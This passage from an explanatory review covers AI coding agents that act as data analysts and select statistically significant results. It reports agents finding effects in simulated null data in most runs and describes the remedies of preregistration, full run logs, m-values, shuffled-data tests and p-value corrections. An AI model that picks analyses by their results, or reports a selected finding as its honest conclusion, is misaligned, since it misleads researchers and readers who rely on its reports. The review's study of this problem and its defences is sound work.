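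Agents may also select results during a single run. *Inference after coding agents* describes simulated datasets with no real effect, on which a test chosen in advance would give a significant result 5% of the time. When asked for "one compelling, defensible finding", four leading agents reported a significant result in 54% to 98% of runs, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 54% and GPT-6.1-Sol at 88%. The prompt encouraged selection, so these rates are probably higher than they would be with a neutral prompt, but researchers often do want a compelling finding. Some agents corrected for the number of tests they had tried, but this did not solve the problem because they had also chosen which tests to count.

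Selection by AI analysts can exaggerate certainty more than it shifts the estimates. Miao and colleagues found that the average significance reported by agents with opposite beliefs about immigration differed by 5.7 sigma, compared with 0.6 sigma for human teams with opposing views. Yet the agents' estimates were closer together than the human teams' estimates.

### Fixing the analysts in advance

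The most direct remedy is to decide which analyses will count before running any of them. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) offers a template for studies in which AI agents are the experimental subjects. Researchers record the exact model versions, settings and prompts, disclose any pilot runs, and separate planned tests from exploratory ones. A collaboration could do the same for AI analysts. It might commit to running each of three models 20 times with a fixed prompt, and to reporting the median and full range of the 60 results instead of choosing among them.

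As the previous section explained, a written plan offers little protection if the data and the models already exist. A large experiment can avoid this problem because it controls its own data and can keep them locked until the plan is final.

Logging every run works for the same reason. If agents can reach the data only through a system that records all their work, nobody can discard an unwelcome analysis without leaving a trace. The log should include the code, since reports leave out many decisions. But if the data are public, a researcher can run the agents elsewhere and log only the runs she wants people to see.

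### Reporting the whole distribution

Bertran and colleagues propose that anyone who publishes an AI analysis should also publish the exact prompts and the range of results from other defensible analyses. Miao and colleagues summarize this range with the m-value. Agents generate and log many plausible analyses, and the m-value is the share whose results are at least as extreme as the published one. If 12 of 1,000 are, the m-value is 0.012, and readers should ask why the researcher chose such an unusual analysis.

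When Miao and colleagues applied the m-value to the human immigration study, 13.5% of the human analyses were among the most extreme 5%, which might mean that human teams had selected their results. But the m-value depends on which analyses the AI agents run. If they try a narrower range of methods than people do, as Gao and Xiao found, some honest human analyses will look extreme only because no agent tried them.

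Gao and Xiao generate that set differently, because running more agents mostly repeats the same choices. One agent lists the possible analysis choices for a published study, and another rejects the invalid ones and decides how to calculate the uncertainty before anyone has an estimate. A program then runs the remaining combinations. They applied this to ten published studies, which cost $28 to $96 each, and reproduced all the original estimates. In two of the ten, no valid alternative gave a statistically significant estimate in the same direction as the published conclusion. Gao and Xiao warn against treating this as a verdict on the studies, since researchers can reasonably disagree about which alternatives are valid, and agents make mistakes.

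AI analysts can also test a written method before a collaboration uses it. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one human team from the football study and let them fill in the details. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's own, so the unwritten details hardly mattered. A physics collaboration could do this with its analysis plan and simulated data before unblinding. If the agents' results differed widely, the collaboration would know which steps to specify more precisely.

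### Testing an analysis after the fact

A researcher with only one finished analysis can still check whether the agent would have found an effect in noise. Rewolinski and colleagues shuffle each column of the data separately, which destroys any relationship between the columns, and run the agent many times on both the real and the shuffled versions. If the two sets of answers overlap heavily, the agent's conclusion doesn't depend on the data. On a dataset about California schools, the agent leaned towards yes on the real data, but its answers overlapped too much with those on the shuffled data for that result to be trustworthy.

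*Inference after coding agents* proposes a correction for the p-value, the probability that noise alone would produce a result at least as strong. The researcher reruns the agent on many random subsets of the data and counts how often it chooses the same analysis. If it chooses that analysis more often on subsets where the p-value is low, it has been selecting by result. The researcher then divides the frequency on those subsets by the overall frequency and multiplies the reported p-value by the ratio. On the immigration data, GPT-6-Luna chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant, so a reported p-value of 0.03 would become about 0.07 and no longer be significant. In simulations, the correction reduced the rate of false findings to nearly the intended 5%.

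The method treats the agent as a black box, so it should also work on newer models. However, it requires many extra runs and an agent that behaves consistently. It also assumes that the researcher wrote the prompt without looking at the results. If she changed the prompt after each disappointing answer, rerunning the agent with the final prompt would not account for her part in the selection.
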